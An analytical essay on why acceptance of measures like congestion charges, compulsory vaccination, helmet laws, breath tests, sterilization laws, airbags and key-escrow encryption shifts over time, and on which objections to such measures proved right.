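Suppose a woman opposes a measure before it starts and supports it a year later, though neither her values nor her beliefs about its effects have changed. If she now supports it only because it exists, she probably opposed it partly because it didn't exist yet. Status quo bias then probably influenced both her early objection and her later approval, so they are equally weak evidence about whether the measure is good.

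Later acceptance is weaker evidence that a measure is good if familiarity alone can lead people to accept it. Suppose that people who judged only on the merits would come to accept 70% of good measures and 20% of bad ones. Acceptance would then be 3.5 times as common for good measures as for bad ones. If 70% of new measures are good, learning that people have accepted one would raise the probability that it is good to 89%. Now suppose that familiarity also leads people to accept half of the measures, good or bad, that they would otherwise have gone on rejecting, so that they accept 85% of good measures and 60% of bad ones. The ratio falls to about 1.4, and acceptance raises the probability to only 77%.

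In this example, continued rejection is still evidence that a measure is bad. After living with the measures, people still reject 40% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones, so a measure they reject at that point has a 53% chance of being bad, up from 30%. An objection that people still hold once they are used to a measure therefore deserves more attention than one held only by people new to it. By this reasoning, Gothenburg's referendum is better evidence against the city's charge than the polls from before the charge began. The lasting opposition in Wales deserves a hearing for the same reason, even though the measured fall in casualties is strong evidence for the measure there.

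A person can also sensibly oppose introducing a measure and later support keeping it. According to Börjesson and Kristoffersson, Stockholm's system cost about €200 million to set up and €22 million a year to run. A taxpayer who thought its benefits were worth €30 million a year might well oppose the plan, because a net gain of €8 million a year would take 25 years to repay the initial cost. Once the city had spent the money, she should vote to keep the system. Her vote would not mean that she had been wrong or was biased.

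People can also change their minds after learning something that no survey covered. The Stockholm surveys covered congestion, but many people had worried about having to rearrange their lives. Eliasson cites interviews in which people discovered that life went on much as before. Someone who had feared being unable to visit her mother would then have good reason to drop that objection, whatever she believed about traffic.

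Someone who drops an objection based on rights may have found a flaw in her argument, or she may have become used to the violation.

### Small intrusions and larger ones

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the computer scientist Johanna Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* (2024) that this second possibility is common with surveillance, and that the law makes it worse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

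1. Many new practices, such as a neighbour's doorbell camera or a watch that records its wearer's movements, reduce privacy only a little. The law usually ignores them because each one seems trivial.
2. People meet such practices again and again, get used to being watched, and become resigned to it.
3. Courts and legislators often decide what counts as a violation of privacy by asking what people reasonably expect.
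4. As people come to expect less privacy, the law protects less of it.
5. A more intrusive practice then seems like a small step, and the process repeats. The law has no fixed point at which it must stop, so it may end up allowing whatever people will tolerate.

This goes further than the habituation argument, because later acceptance becomes a legal reason to permit more. It also explains why someone might object strongly to a measure that does little harm by itself. Stockholm's charge relies on cameras that read the number plate of each car crossing the ring. A resident could accept the charge and still worry that it gets people used to cameras that record where they drive.

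The third step is partly out of date for American police searches. In *Chatrie* and *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court protected location records even though people had carried phones for years. But a court can do this only if its judges remember or look up how much privacy people could once expect.

If the second and fifth steps are right, people who accept a small measure will be readier to accept a larger one. The evidence from the road charges is mixed. In Oslo, opposition revived when politicians proposed a higher toll, even though people had been paying the existing one for years. In Stockholm in 2013, 47% of city residents wanted to extend the charge to the motorway, whereas only 34% had supported the original charge just before it began. When the extension came in 2016, along with a 75% rise in the peak charge, the media hardly criticized it. That fits the argument, but it could also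 be because Stockholmers had learned that such charges work.

Tolls are an imperfect test because drivers see what they pay, while the intrusions that worry Hartzog and his co-authors are mostly easy to overlook. A better test would be to survey people about police cameras before and after doorbell cameras arrive on their street, and to survey people on streets without doorbell cameras at the same times. If support for police cameras rose where doorbell cameras were installed, even though people there had learned nothing new about crime or police conduct, the argument would be much stronger.

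### Telling learning from rationalization

If people have learned that a measure is better than they thought, their beliefs about it should have changed. In Stockholm, beliefs about congestion changed much less than support did, which counts against such learning. In New York, Yang found that knowledge and support rose together. But opinions can also shape beliefs. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Börjesson describes a "feedback loop" in which liking a charge and believing that it works reinforce each other. Surveying the same people several times would help show which came first.

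It also matters whether the new beliefs are correct. In early 2025, three-quarters of voters who regularly commuted into New York's toll zone said there was less traffic, according to Audacy's *6 in 10 NYC voters want congestion pricing to continue*. They seem to have been right. *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), a statement from the MTA, which runs the toll, reports that traffic in the zone fell 11% and crashes fell 7% over the first year. In Stockholm, a larger share of people said in 2011 than in any earlier survey that the charge had no effect, although traffic was still down. Many of them supported the charge anyway, so their approval can't have come from an accurate view of its effect on traffic.

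Repeal offers a third test. People who have learned that a measure is good should want it back after it ends, while those who supported it only because it was in force should lose interest or start to favour the new arrangement. Stockholm unintentionally ran something close to this test. In April 2006, with the charge in force, 53% of people in the county supported it, which suggests about 56% in the city. In September, after the city had switched it off, 53% of city voters chose to restore it. Support therefore fell by perhaps three points, and most of the gain since 2005 remained.

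This is the best evidence in the Stockholm data that people had done more than accept whatever was in place. But it is unclear what the status quo was in September 2006. The charge had been off for only a few weeks, the cameras were still standing, and voters knew they were deciding whether the charge would return. A longer gap would be a better test, especially if researchers surveyed the same people before the measure began, while it was in force and several months after it ended.

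## Rights-based objections to vaccination, helmets and breath tests

Opinion polls can show that people have stopped minding a safety measure, but not whether it violates a right. Courts and legislatures have had to decide that question for smallpox vaccination, motorcycle helmets and roadside breath tests, where objectors said the state was taking something it had no authority to take. Each dispute lasted for decades, so we can compare the objectors' claims with what happened.

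### Smallpox vaccination in England

From 1853, parents in England and Wales had to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox or pay a fine. An Act of 1867 let magistrates fine parents repeatedly over the same child, and parents who didn't pay could lose their furniture or go to prison. Officials had no power to take a child and vaccinate it by force.

Mary Hume-Rothery, secretary of the National Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League, thought it indecent in a free country "even to talk of legalising bodily assault", according to Blume's *Anti vaccination movements and interpretations*. A writer in the Royal Cornwall Gazette in 1899, quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), claimed "the right to protect healthy children from calf-lymph defilement". Hume-Rothery's objection rests on a right of the child, while the Cornish writer's rests on a right of the parent. If vaccination is good for the child,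 the child's interests count against the parent's claim. Neither objector can appeal to the principle that people may risk their own lives, because the person at risk was a baby.

Leicester became the centre of resistance. In *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889*, Ross (1967) links the hostility to the smallpox epidemic of 1871–72, which killed more than 300 people in the town even though its medical officer thought vaccination had been "sedulously attended to". Prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. Courts imprisoned parents 61 times between 1869 and 1884, though many could have paid a fine instead. The share of babies born in the town who were successfully vaccinated fell from 84% in 1873 to 36% in 1883. Delegates from more than fifty towns joined a protest in Leicester in March 1885. A year later, voters gave opponents of compulsion a majority on the Board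 of Guardians, the local body responsible for enforcing the law.

Leicester's alternative, which its health officers used from 1877, was to isolate smallpox patients in hospital, quarantine people who had been near them, and disinfect their homes. The town still used vaccination, however. Glover pointed out in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that its first line of defence was "a cordon of revaccinated persons" around each case, including nurses, inspectors and others in the patient's house. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, include Leicester's method in the history of ring vaccination, which targets each patient's contacts and later helped to eradicate smallpox.

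Two outbreaks in the 1890s allow a rough test of the method. Gloucester's authorities, like Leicester's, had refused to enforce vaccination. *An Object Lesson for Antivaccinists*, an 1896 medical editorial, reports 1,300 cases in Gloucester in three and a half months, or about one for every 32 inhabitants. *Progress in Medicine*, a review of medical news, counts 331 cases in Leicester, then a town of about 175,000 people, or roughly one for every 530. Two towns can't prove much, but they do show that general neglect of infant vaccination didn't always lead to an outbreak as widespread as Gloucester's.

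The Leicester figures also count against the view that vaccination was useless. One of 178 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients. Age may explain part of this gap, because most of the town's adults had been vaccinated as children and smallpox was especially dangerous to the very young. The gap is still hard to reconcile with the view of Leicester's MP, P. A. Taylor, that vaccination was a "baseless superstition", or with *Vaccination a Delusion*, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace's 1898 attack on the vaccination laws.

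### What the objectors had right about the vaccine

Edward Jenner, who published the first account of vaccination in 1798, believed that it protected people for life. The Royal Commission on Vaccination, which Parliament set up in 1889 after pressure from Leicester, concluded instead that protection was strongest for nine or ten years and then declined rapidly, according to the summary in the Westminster Medical Officer of Health's *Annual report upon the public health & sanitary condition*. The law required one vaccination in infancy, which left many adults much less safe than officials had promised. People in Leicester who saw vaccinated neighbours die in 1872 had noticed a real limit to vaccination's protection.

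The vaccine could also be dangerous. In its final report, reprinted in the New Sydenham Society's *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results*, the Commission admitted that smallpox had contaminated an important early supply. For most of the century, vaccinators took fluid from a blister on one baby's arm and put it into the next baby's, which occasionally passed on syphilis. The Commission wanted the state to make vaccine from calves available to every vaccinator, and arm-to-arm vaccination ended in England in 1898. The Cornish writer who complained of "calf-lymph defilement" a year later was objecting to the safer product.

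When smallpox was common, a child was generally safer vaccinated than unvaccinated, even with the old vaccine, so none of this shows that parents were right to refuse. But a parent whose first child had fallen ill after vaccination had a better reason to hesitate than officials admitted, and the Commission found that local resistance often began with such a case.

### The exemption of 1898

The Commission asked the 648 boards of guardians in England and Wales whether they were enforcing the vaccination law. Of the 620 that replied, 122 were not, although 46 of these said they were waiting for the Commission to report. Courts had imprisoned the guardians of Keighley for refusing to prosecute parents, but the guardians still refused after their release.

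According to the New Sydenham Society's text, the Commission thought that a parent "can have no inherent right" to prevent a vaccination that benefits both child and community. It declined to discuss whether the state may compel a parent who sincerely believes that vaccination would hurt the child. It assumed that the state may, and then argued for an exemption anyway:

1. The purpose of the law is to get as many people vaccinated as possible, not to punish misguided parents.
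2. Most parents who fail to vaccinate are careless or busy, and a small penalty or a little trouble is enough to move them.
3. Determined objectors will pay the fine or go to prison, so punishing them produces few vaccinations.
4. Their neighbours come to see them as martyrs, and opposition spreads.
5. So the law will produce more vaccinations if it exempts sincere objectors, provided that claiming the exemption takes at least as much trouble as vaccinating the child.

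Figures from Scotland, where an official vaccinator visited the homes of parents who had missed the deadline, support the second step. The Scottish lists for the second half of 1892 had 6,613 defaulters, but officials attributed only 50 of the missing vaccinations to a parent's refusal. The Scottish system may have made objectors rarer, however, so they could have made up a larger share of defaulters in England.

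Four commissioners wanted to go further and drop compulsion altogether. The Westminster Medical Officer of Health records that they thought home visits would reach most negligent parents. Parliament chose the exemption instead. Under the Vaccination Act of 1898, parents could escape the penalty if, within four months of the birth, they satisfied two justices or a magistrate that they had a conscientious objection. Some magistrates were reluctant to accept these objections, and a law of 1907 replaced the hearing with a signed declaration. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), published in a medical weekly, puts the cost of the declaration at between one shilling and one shilling and sixpence.

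By the 1920s vaccinators were reaching fewer than half of English babies, and compulsion ended in 1948. The Commission had written that it could not contemplate "without dismay" what might happen if isolation replaced vaccination and then failed. No such disaster followed, partly because health officers had become good at isolating patients and tracing their contacts and a much milder strain of smallpox had become the most common. Vaccination saved a great many lives, but it is much less clear how many of them compulsion saved, because most parents would have vaccinated without being compelled and repeated fines turned some towns against the practice.

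### Jacobson's five dollars

In February 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered everyone not vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused, and a court fined him $5. Unlike the parents in Leicester, he was objecting to his own vaccination, and he told the U.S. Supreme Court that compulsory vaccination was "hostile to the inherent right of every freeman to care for his own body", according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

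The Supreme Court ruled against Jacobson by seven votes to two in 1905. Justice Harlan wrote that the Constitution gives no one an absolute right to be free from restraint, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic as a person may defend himself against an attacker. He reasoned that if Jacobson could refuse, so could everyone else, and one person's views could then endanger a whole city.

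Jacobson had also offered to prove that vaccination often injured people, that it had made him very ill as a child, and that his son had suffered too. The Massachusetts courts refused to hear this evidence, and Harlan agreed that it didn't matter. Most of it concerned a general dispute about vaccines that the legislature was entitled to settle. Jacobson had not offered to show that vaccination would be unsafe for him in 1902. Harlan thought that courts could protect an adult who showed that his health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree."

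Harlan's treatment of the evidence is less convincing than his comparison with self-defence. He relied on the "common belief" that vaccination works, and quoted a New York court that said legislators may act on what people believe promotes their welfare, "whether it does in fact or not". That belief happened to be true, but a judge who follows this rule cannot stop a harmful measure that most people mistakenly think is useful. In 1927 the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* in *Buck v. Bell* when it allowed a state to sterilize people against their will.

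### Motorcycle helmets

Unlike a vaccine, a motorcycle helmet protects almost nobody except the person using it. From 1966, the federal government could cut highway funding to states that didn't require helmets, and nearly all states soon required them. Cycle World's *The Scene* called this threat the "Federal Blackjack" and praised the states that resisted "Big Brother".

In Michigan, the American Motorcycle Association sued the state police, whose director was Frederick Davids. It quoted Mill's maxim that people are not accountable to society for actions that concern only themselves. Judge Miller (1968), in *American Motorcycle Ass'n v. Department of State Police*, went through the state's replies and rejected each one:

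- A stone or an insect might hit a bareheaded rider, who could lose control and hurt someone else. Miller called this "a strained effort to justify what is admittedly wholesome legislation". If flying objects were the real concern, the state could require windshields.
- The state needs healthy citizens who can support themselves. Miller thought this could lead to unlimited paternalism.
- The state may regulate its highways. Miller answered that this would also let it make car drivers wear helmets or seat belts for their own protection.

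The court struck down the law, citing Justice Brandeis's "right to be let alone", even though state police figures showed 11.5 deaths per 10,000 registered motorcycles, compared with 5.2 per 10,000 vehicles of all kinds.

The remark about seat belts was an accurate forecast. Michigan began requiring front-seat occupants to wear them in 1985, and few people now find this absurd. But Miller used the comparison to show that the state's argument had no limit, and later acceptance of belt laws doesn't set one. Anyone who thinks belt laws are justified can use the same comparison to conclude that helmet laws are too. The comparison shows only that both laws are justified or neither is, unless there is a relevant difference between them.

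Most other courts upheld helmet laws. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a rider's conviction in *Commonwealth v. Howie* (1968). One New York judge relied on the danger that beetles and bees pose to riders. A federal court in Massachusetts gave a more serious reason in 1972, observing that "society picks the person up off the highway", takes him to a public hospital and may have to support his family. Michigan's legislature passed a new helmet law in 1969, and in *People v. Poucher* (1976) the Michigan Supreme Court sided with the courts that had refused to follow Miller. According to a note in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* (1949), the court reasoned that helmets could reduce the civil and criminal liability of drivers who collide with motorcycles.

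That argument has the fault Miller complained of. Almost any precaution reduces somebody else's possible liability, so by this reasoning almost no risk would count as a risk to oneself alone. The argument about public expense is better because states can estimate the bills. A representative of Montana's doctors listed them for the state legislature's Human Services and Aging Committee (1987) and concluded that riders would give up "very little freedom" for a substantial public benefit. But a state that pays for injured riders also pays for injured climbers and for smokers with lung cancer. Cycle World's *Common Sense* (1972) described the constitutional argument as nearly lost and called it "a far more valid objection" that the law didn't treat motorcyclists consistently with others. A state could answer this by showing that helmets prevent unusually expensive injuries and burden the wearer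 unusually little, which is probably true.

### Deaths after states repealed their helmet laws

In 1976 Congress took away the federal government's power to withhold the highway money. Over the next four years more than half the states repealed their helmet laws or limited them to young riders. Watson, Zador and Wilks compared these states with the ones that kept their laws, and estimated in 1980 that deaths were 38% higher than otherwise expected.

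Death counts can mislead because some people ride more when they don't have to wear a helmet. To avoid this problem, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety measured deaths per thousand motorcyclists in crashes when they studied Florida, which in 2000 stopped requiring helmets for riders aged 21 or over with at least $10,000 of medical insurance. This rate rose by about a quarter, roughly what we would expect if many riders stopped wearing helmets. A Cochrane review found that helmets reduce a crashed rider's risk of death by about 42% and of head injury by about 69%.

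Michigan relaxed its motorcycle helmet law in April 2012. Riders aged 21 or over can go without a helmet if they have $20,000 of medical insurance and either some riding experience or a safety course. Carter and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the change with those in the year after. The share of riders in crashes who wore a helmet fell from 93% to 71%. Among injured riders in hospital trauma records, the share with head injuries rose from 43% to 50%. But the share of riders in crashes who died hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%.

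The unchanged death rate doesn't show that the repeal was harmless. If a helmet cuts the risk of death by 40%, a fall in helmet use from 93% to 71% should raise the death rate among riders who crash by about 14%, from 3.3% to nearly 3.8%. A single state has too few motorcycle deaths in a year for researchers to detect a rise of that size reliably. The increase in head injuries is consistent with the other studies.

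Fewer than twenty states now require every rider to wear a helmet, so the objectors largely won in legislatures after losing in court. The insurance conditions in Florida and Michigan are meant to address the argument about public expense while respecting the rider's choice. They do so only in part, since $20,000 would pay for very little of the care a severe brain injury requires.

### Breath tests in Britain and Australia

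Before 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had made a driver unfit to drive, often with a police doctor's account of how the driver walked and talked. The Road Safety Act 1967 set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and introduced a roadside breath test. The government had first proposed to let police test drivers at random. Critics said this would infringe the liberty of innocent motorists and damage relations between police and public, and ministers dropped the proposal. The Act instead let police test only drivers whom they suspected of drinking or who had committed a traffic offence or been in an accident.

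In the first year of its breath-test law, Britain had about 1,150 fewer road deaths than in the year before. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that casualties on weekend nights, when drinking is most common, at first fell by about two-thirds. The benefit faded within a few years. He thought drivers had overestimated their chance of being tested, then learned from experience how small it was.

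Random testing is meant to keep that chance high. The Australian state of Victoria introduced it in 1976, but at first police tested too few drivers to have much lasting effect. New South Wales began in December 1982 with heavy publicity, and in the first year its police did about one test for every three licensed drivers. Road deaths fell 23%, from 1,253 in 1982 to 966 in 1983. A recession may have contributed. But unlike weekend casualties in Britain, deaths did not return to their earlier level, and the share of fatal crashes that involved alcohol fell a great deal over the following decades.

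British police may stop any vehicle, but they still may not breath-test drivers at random, so British law still reflects the objection of 1966. If random testing would have reduced deaths in Britain as it did in New South Wales, keeping the rule has led to many deaths, including those of people who had accepted no risk from drink-driving.

### Michigan's checkpoint

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) concerned a checkpoint that police ran for 75 minutes one night in Saginaw County. They stopped all 126 cars that arrived and looked for signs of drinking. Each stop took about 25 seconds, so the drivers were delayed by less than an hour in total. Police arrested two drivers, one of whom had tried to drive through. The drivers had done nothing to attract suspicion before the stops, and several Michigan drivers argued that police need a reason to stop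 a particular person.

The Court upheld the checkpoint by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that each stop was a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, but he thought the intrusion was slight and the danger from drunk drivers was serious. He distinguished checkpoints from stops by a lone patrol, which the Court had forbidden in 1979 when officers chose cars at their own discretion. At a checkpoint, drivers can see that police are stopping everyone. Rehnquist also held that judges should consider the fear a stop causes in law-abiding drivers, not a drunk driver's fear of being caught.

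One of Justice Stevens's two main replies in his dissent was that nobody had shown that checkpoints work. Maryland had stopped 41,000 drivers at checkpoints and arrested 143 of them, and Stevens thought ordinary patrols would have caught more with the same officers. Michigan's police said their aim was to deter people from drinking and driving. Stevens agreed that deterrence would be a good reason for checkpoints, but said the police would then have to count crimes prevented instead of arrests made. In the only comparison he had, alcohol-related accidents had fallen by 10% in a Maryland county with checkpoints and by 11% in one without them.

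Stevens was right about what the state had to show, but later evidence contradicts his doubts about whether checkpoints work. A 2014 review of American programmes found that well-publicised checkpoints reduced fatal crashes involving alcohol by around 9%. Field studies also found that officers who relied on a brief conversation waved through many drivers who were over the limit. This weakens the claim by both Stevens and Justice Brennan that police can find drunk drivers well enough by watching how they drive.

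Stevens's other reply concerned the right itself. He objected to surprise, to stops at night, and to the power of police to choose the place and detain a driver over a flushed face or an unbuttoned shirt. He did not object to testing people without suspicion, and thought a state could require every driver on a toll road to take the same breath test at a permanent checkpoint. Levy (1992), in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz 496 U.S. 444 (1990)*, considers this more intrusive than the brief stops Stevens wanted to forbid, and thinks the concession weakened his case. The concession does weaken his case if we measure intrusion by how much police learn about each driver. But if the danger is that officers will pick on people they dislike, Stevens was consistent, because an officer has much less room for prejudice when every driver takes the same test.

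The drivers eventually won. The case went back to Michigan, whose own Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that the checkpoints violated the state constitution.

### Rights overridden and rights never held

When the state overrides a person's right for a good reason, she still has a legitimate complaint, and the state owes her something, such as a milder measure if one would work, an exemption if her burden is unusually heavy, or compensation if she is harmed. If she never had the right, the state owes her none of this.

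Rehnquist could ignore a drunk driver's fear of the checkpoint because a drunk driver never had a right to avoid detection. A sober driver does have a claim not to be stopped without a reason, but losing 25 seconds is a small burden compared with the considerable risk to others. By Stevens's own count, crashes involving legally intoxicated people killed 18,501 people in 1988, including 8,291 who were not the drunk drivers. The sober driver can still insist that officers treat everyone alike, because doing so burdens the state very little.

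Jacobson also seems to have had a right that the state overrode. Harlan's exception for people whom vaccination would seriously harm makes little sense if citizens have no claim over their own bodies. Governments have since gone further and compensated people injured by vaccines, Britain since 1979 and the United States since the late 1980s. The parents in Leicester had a weaker claim, because a parent's authority exists largely for the child's benefit. Parliament exempted them because punishing them had failed.

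Of the three measures, helmet laws are the hardest to defend against a rights-based objection. An adult who rides without a helmet mainly endangers herself, and she can know this as well as the legislature does. The repeal studies show that her choice is dangerous, but they don't settle whether she has a right to make it. A supporter of helmet laws has to argue either that the public's expenses are large enough to override her right, or that the state may sometimes protect competent adults from themselves. The second argument better reflects why most people support these laws, but it needs a limit, because without one it could also justify banning mountaineering.

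### Old limits and lasting principles

Part of the objection to breath tests depended on older technology. When officers could detect drink only from a driver's behaviour, they had to suspect someone before they could get any evidence. The rule that police should test only those who already seem drunk reflects that old constraint, much like the limits Surden describes. But a driver who had drunk too much and hid it well never had a right to go undetected. The concern about officials choosing their targets at will is much older, and it still applies.

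The complaint that vaccination could spread syphilis was sound in 1870, but the vaccine itself improved, and the complaint was out of date once vaccinators stopped taking fluid from other children. The claim that the state needs a strong reason to put something into a person's body doesn't depend on how pure the vaccine is, although a purer vaccine makes that requirement easier to meet. Whether the state meets it also depends on the disease. The United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972 because the risk of catching smallpox there had fallen below the risk from the vaccine. By then, a law that had been justified in Cambridge in 1902 would have been indefensible.

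Mill's principle doesn't depend on the limits of older technology, but the claim that a rider's injuries concern nobody else was more plausible before modern medicine. In 1920, a rider with a severe head injury usually died or recovered at little public expense. Surgeons and intensive care units can now keep many such patients alive, and some need care for the rest of their lives. An objector who relies on Mill today needs to say who should pay for that care.

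## Safety measures whose critics proved right, and how to count cases

Mary Hume-Rothery called compulsory vaccination a bodily assault. On much the same principle, she also campaigned against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which let police make women undergo internal examinations. Most people today think she was wrong about vaccination and right about the Acts, so we can infer little about either measure from her objection alone.

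### The Contagious Diseases Acts

Parliament passed the Contagious Diseases Acts between 1864 and 1869 to protect soldiers and sailors from syphilis and gonorrhoea. The Acts eventually covered eighteen garrison towns and ports, where plain-clothes police could identify a woman as a "common prostitute", a term the Acts did not define. She then had to submit to regular internal examinations or risk prison, unless she convinced a magistrate that the police were mistaken. Doctors could detain an infected woman in hospital for up to nine months. The Acts did not require men to be examined, and the army had stopped inspecting its own soldiers in 1859, partly because the men resented it.

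In 1869 Josephine Butler and Elizabeth Wolstenholme founded the Ladies National Association to fight for the repeal of the Acts. The women who signed its public protest, including Florence Nightingale, claimed that the Acts stripped women of ordinary legal safeguards and punished only women for a vice that men shared. They distrusted the police, who now had power over women's reputations and freedom. They also doubted that examining only women would reduce disease.

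The claim about rights has held up best. A royal commission replied in 1871 that prostitutes acted for gain, while their customers were merely indulging "a natural impulse". But a man's motive doesn't affect whether he can infect someone, and it is hard to see why a law against infection should ignore the customers who spread it.

The distrust was reasonable too, because police needed little evidence and an accused woman had no jury. In 1875 Jane Percy, a music-hall singer in Aldershot, drowned herself after police pressed her and her teenage daughter to submit to examination. One case can't show how often police abused their power, but Butler's supporters had warned of this kind of abuse.

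Their prediction about disease is harder to judge. Fewer soldiers had syphilis sores in towns under the Acts than elsewhere, but gonorrhoea hardly changed. Doctors had no blood test for syphilis until 1906 and no effective drug until 1910, so they were detaining women they could neither reliably diagnose nor cure. Venereal disease in the army at home also fell in the decade after repeal. The Acts may still have prevented some infections, but that would not refute the critics' claim about rights.

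The House of Commons condemned compulsory examination in 1883, by 182 votes to 110, and Parliament repealed the Acts in 1886.

### Sterilization and the vaccination precedent

In 1907 Indiana passed the first American law allowing the state to sterilize people against their will. By the 1960s American states had sterilized about 60,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them women. Supporters defended these laws as a way to protect later generations from low intelligence, epilepsy and a tendency to crime, which they believed ran in families.

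Critics objected to compulsory sterilization before most states adopted it. Governor Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania vetoed a sterilization bill in 1905, calling it cruelty to helpless people whom the state had promised to protect and saying that scientists, like other specialists, sometimes need restraining. In 1913 New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down an order to sterilize a woman with epilepsy. The judges asked where such a power would stop and suggested that some communities might next treat racial differences as grounds for sterilization. North Carolina later sterilized more than 7,000 people, and Black women were heavily over-represented among them.

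There was also a mathematical objection. Many supporters thought that "feeble-mindedness" came from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit a copy from both parents. Suppose a fraction q of all copies of the gene are the harmful version, so that q² of the population is affected. If no affected person has children, the fraction in the next generation is:

new q = q ÷ (1 + q)

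This means that 1/q goes up by one in each generation. If one person in 100 is affected, q is 0.1 and 1/q is 10. For only one in 1,000 to be affected, 1/q has to reach about 31.6, which takes 22 generations, or more than 500 years. Getting to one in 10,000 takes 90 generations. So even if the supporters had been right about heredity, sterilizing affected people would have achieved very little within anyone's lifetime. The geneticist Reginald Punnett, who was sympathetic to eugenics, published figures like these in 1917.

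Ten years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one. Justice Holmes cited the vaccination case, *Jacobson*, and wrote that its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Carrie Buck faced irreversible surgery without any epidemic, whereas Jacobson had faced a $5 fine during one.

The state's evidence was also bad. Officials claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby all had the same hereditary defect. Buck said she had become pregnant after a rape. Her foster parents then had her committed to an institution. Her lawyer, a former member of that institution's board, called no witnesses for her. Her daughter, who died at eight, made her school's honour roll.

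All three kinds of objection were right in this case. The objection about rights would have been enough on its own, because sterilizing Buck would have been wrong even if the science had been sound. The objections based on distrust and on predictions also helped, because people who disagreed with Pennypacker about rights could have asked who had chosen Buck's lawyer or checked Punnett's arithmetic.

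### The first airbags

When the federal government required automatic crash protection in 1984, opponents of airbags complained about the cost and, according to Automotive Fleet, warned that a bag inflating at well over 100 mph could hurt people, particularly children. An airbag had already killed an unbelted child in one of the roughly 10,000 cars that General Motors fitted with them in the mid-1970s. The company raised the problem again in 1979, and supporters of airbags replied that its engineers had solved it.

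NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. By November 1996, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people and killed 52, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*. They had saved about 1,500 drivers and killed 19, but on the passenger side they had saved only 164 people and killed 33, of whom 32 were children. NHTSA estimated that if every car had such airbags and nothing else changed, the passenger bags would save 714 people aged 13 or over each year and kill 128 children, with no children counted among the people saved.

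The air bags were so powerful partly because NHTSA required them to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a crash at up to 30 mph, since few Americans wore seat belts in 1984. A child who had slid forward during braking, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, could be inches from the bag when it burst out. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, concluded in 1996 that NHTSA's tests did not represent real crashes and asked the agency to test with children out of position.

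Changing the bags was risky too, because NHTSA feared that weaker ones might let more unbelted adults die than the number of children they saved. It let carmakers reduce the force anyway, and in the 1998 and 1999 models pressure in the bag rose 24 to 30% more slowly. Researchers later found that with the redesigned bags, adults were no more likely to die in frontal crashes and children were less likely to. From 1997, owners with a good reason, such as a child who had to ride in the front seat to be watched, could get permission to fit an off switch. Parents also learned to put children in the back. The share who thought the front seat was safe for a child of eight or under fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002.

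First-generation and later airbags killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008, but only one in 2008, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. IIHS cites an estimate that frontal airbags had saved 70,059 lives by the end of 2019.

Opponents of airbags in 1984 correctly predicted the danger to children. That danger was a reason to test the bags with child-sized dummies and warn parents before the cars went on sale, but it was not a reason to do without airbags.

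### Access for the police, and for others

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The government would keep a key for each chip, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. The programme was officially voluntary (ACM 1994), but companies that wanted to export products with strong encryption had few other choices, because the government restricted such exports as munitions.

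Computer scientists objected at once. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that they mainly asked why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt, how officials would protect the stored keys, and why anyone should trust an encryption method that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed in secret. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, answered that such critics suffered from "romantic high-tech anarchism", according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

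Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, obtained a device from the NSA and tested whether it guaranteed the police access. In 1994 he showed that a user could keep the encryption while making the government's key useless. He thinks the plan would have failed without this flaw too, because the store of keys would have attracted spies and because software could already encrypt calls more cheaply than a special chip. The government had abandoned the plan by the end of the decade.

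So few people used Clipper that nobody learned whether intruders would have stolen its keys. Telephone networks with built-in wiretapping functions provided a closer test. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and security researchers warned that other people would gain access too. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions of a Greek mobile network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

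In November 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers stole call records and private communications, and copied information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders", according to CISA (2024). TechRadar's *FBI confirms Chinese hackers accessed US government official devices, networks* and other trade reports interpret this to mean that the hackers entered a wiretap system. The official wording is narrower, but the information would be valuable to a foreign spy service either way because it could reveal whom American investigators were watching.

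The wiretap access that Congress required was only part of the problem. An FBI official told reporters that the hackers also took records of who had called whom, mostly for people around Washington (Axios, *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024). Phone companies keep such records for their own purposes, so the hackers could have stolen them even without that requirement.

The police had also predicted that criminals would hide behind encryption if the government had no key. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. But later annual reports list hundreds of wiretaps that investigators could not decipher, and police may not attempt a wiretap they expect to fail.

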